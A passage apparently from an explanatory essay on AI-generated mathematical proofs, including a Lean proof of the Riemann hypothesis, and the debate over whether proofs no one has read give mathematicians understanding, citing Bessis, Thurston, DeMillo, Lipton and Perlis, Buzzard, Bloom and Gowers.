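A critic can still argue that models need closely related methods in their training text, because the model had them for the unit distance proof. The mathematical results are also consistent with Marcus's suggestion that the successes depend on answers a computer can check, since checking is easiest in mathematics. And a proof about polynomials is little evidence of whether a model knows what a coconut is, or whether it could have thought of Einstein's falling man.

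### Proof and understanding

A separate objection is that mathematicians want more than proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem he considers one of his best, although it was easy to prove and even to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Others later used those definitions in a 700-page book. He quotes Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding" and that theorems alone are not enough.

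In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work. They doubted that long, tedious proofs that computer programs are correct would inspire much confidence, because no one would do this with them.

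Lean has weakened their argument about confidence. The day after Alpöge's announcement, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library said they had "full confidence" in a proof that no one had read. Their argument about understanding is still strong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

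De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By this definition the Lean code isn't yet a proof. But the code still establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it now hold unconditionally. The definition also gives no reason to reject AI proofs in general. People digested the unit distance argument into a few pages, and within days of the Jacobian announcement they had explained the map and found infinitely many others.

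Bloom thinks mathematicians can learn from AI proofs. He asked whether people understand discrete geometry better after the unit distance result, and answered "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has much more to offer the subject than they had suspected. He added that some would be disappointed by the lack of new geometric tools. Much of the understanding came later, from the people who simplified the proof, so they share the credit for it.

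Gowers, writing a month after Bessis, agrees that mathematicians do more than solve problems, but guesses that AI will soon be good at "building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions". The results of 2026 hardly test his guess, because people had already stated the problem in nearly all of them. A definition introduced by a model would be better evidence if mathematicians adopted it in their own work, as they did with Bessis's.
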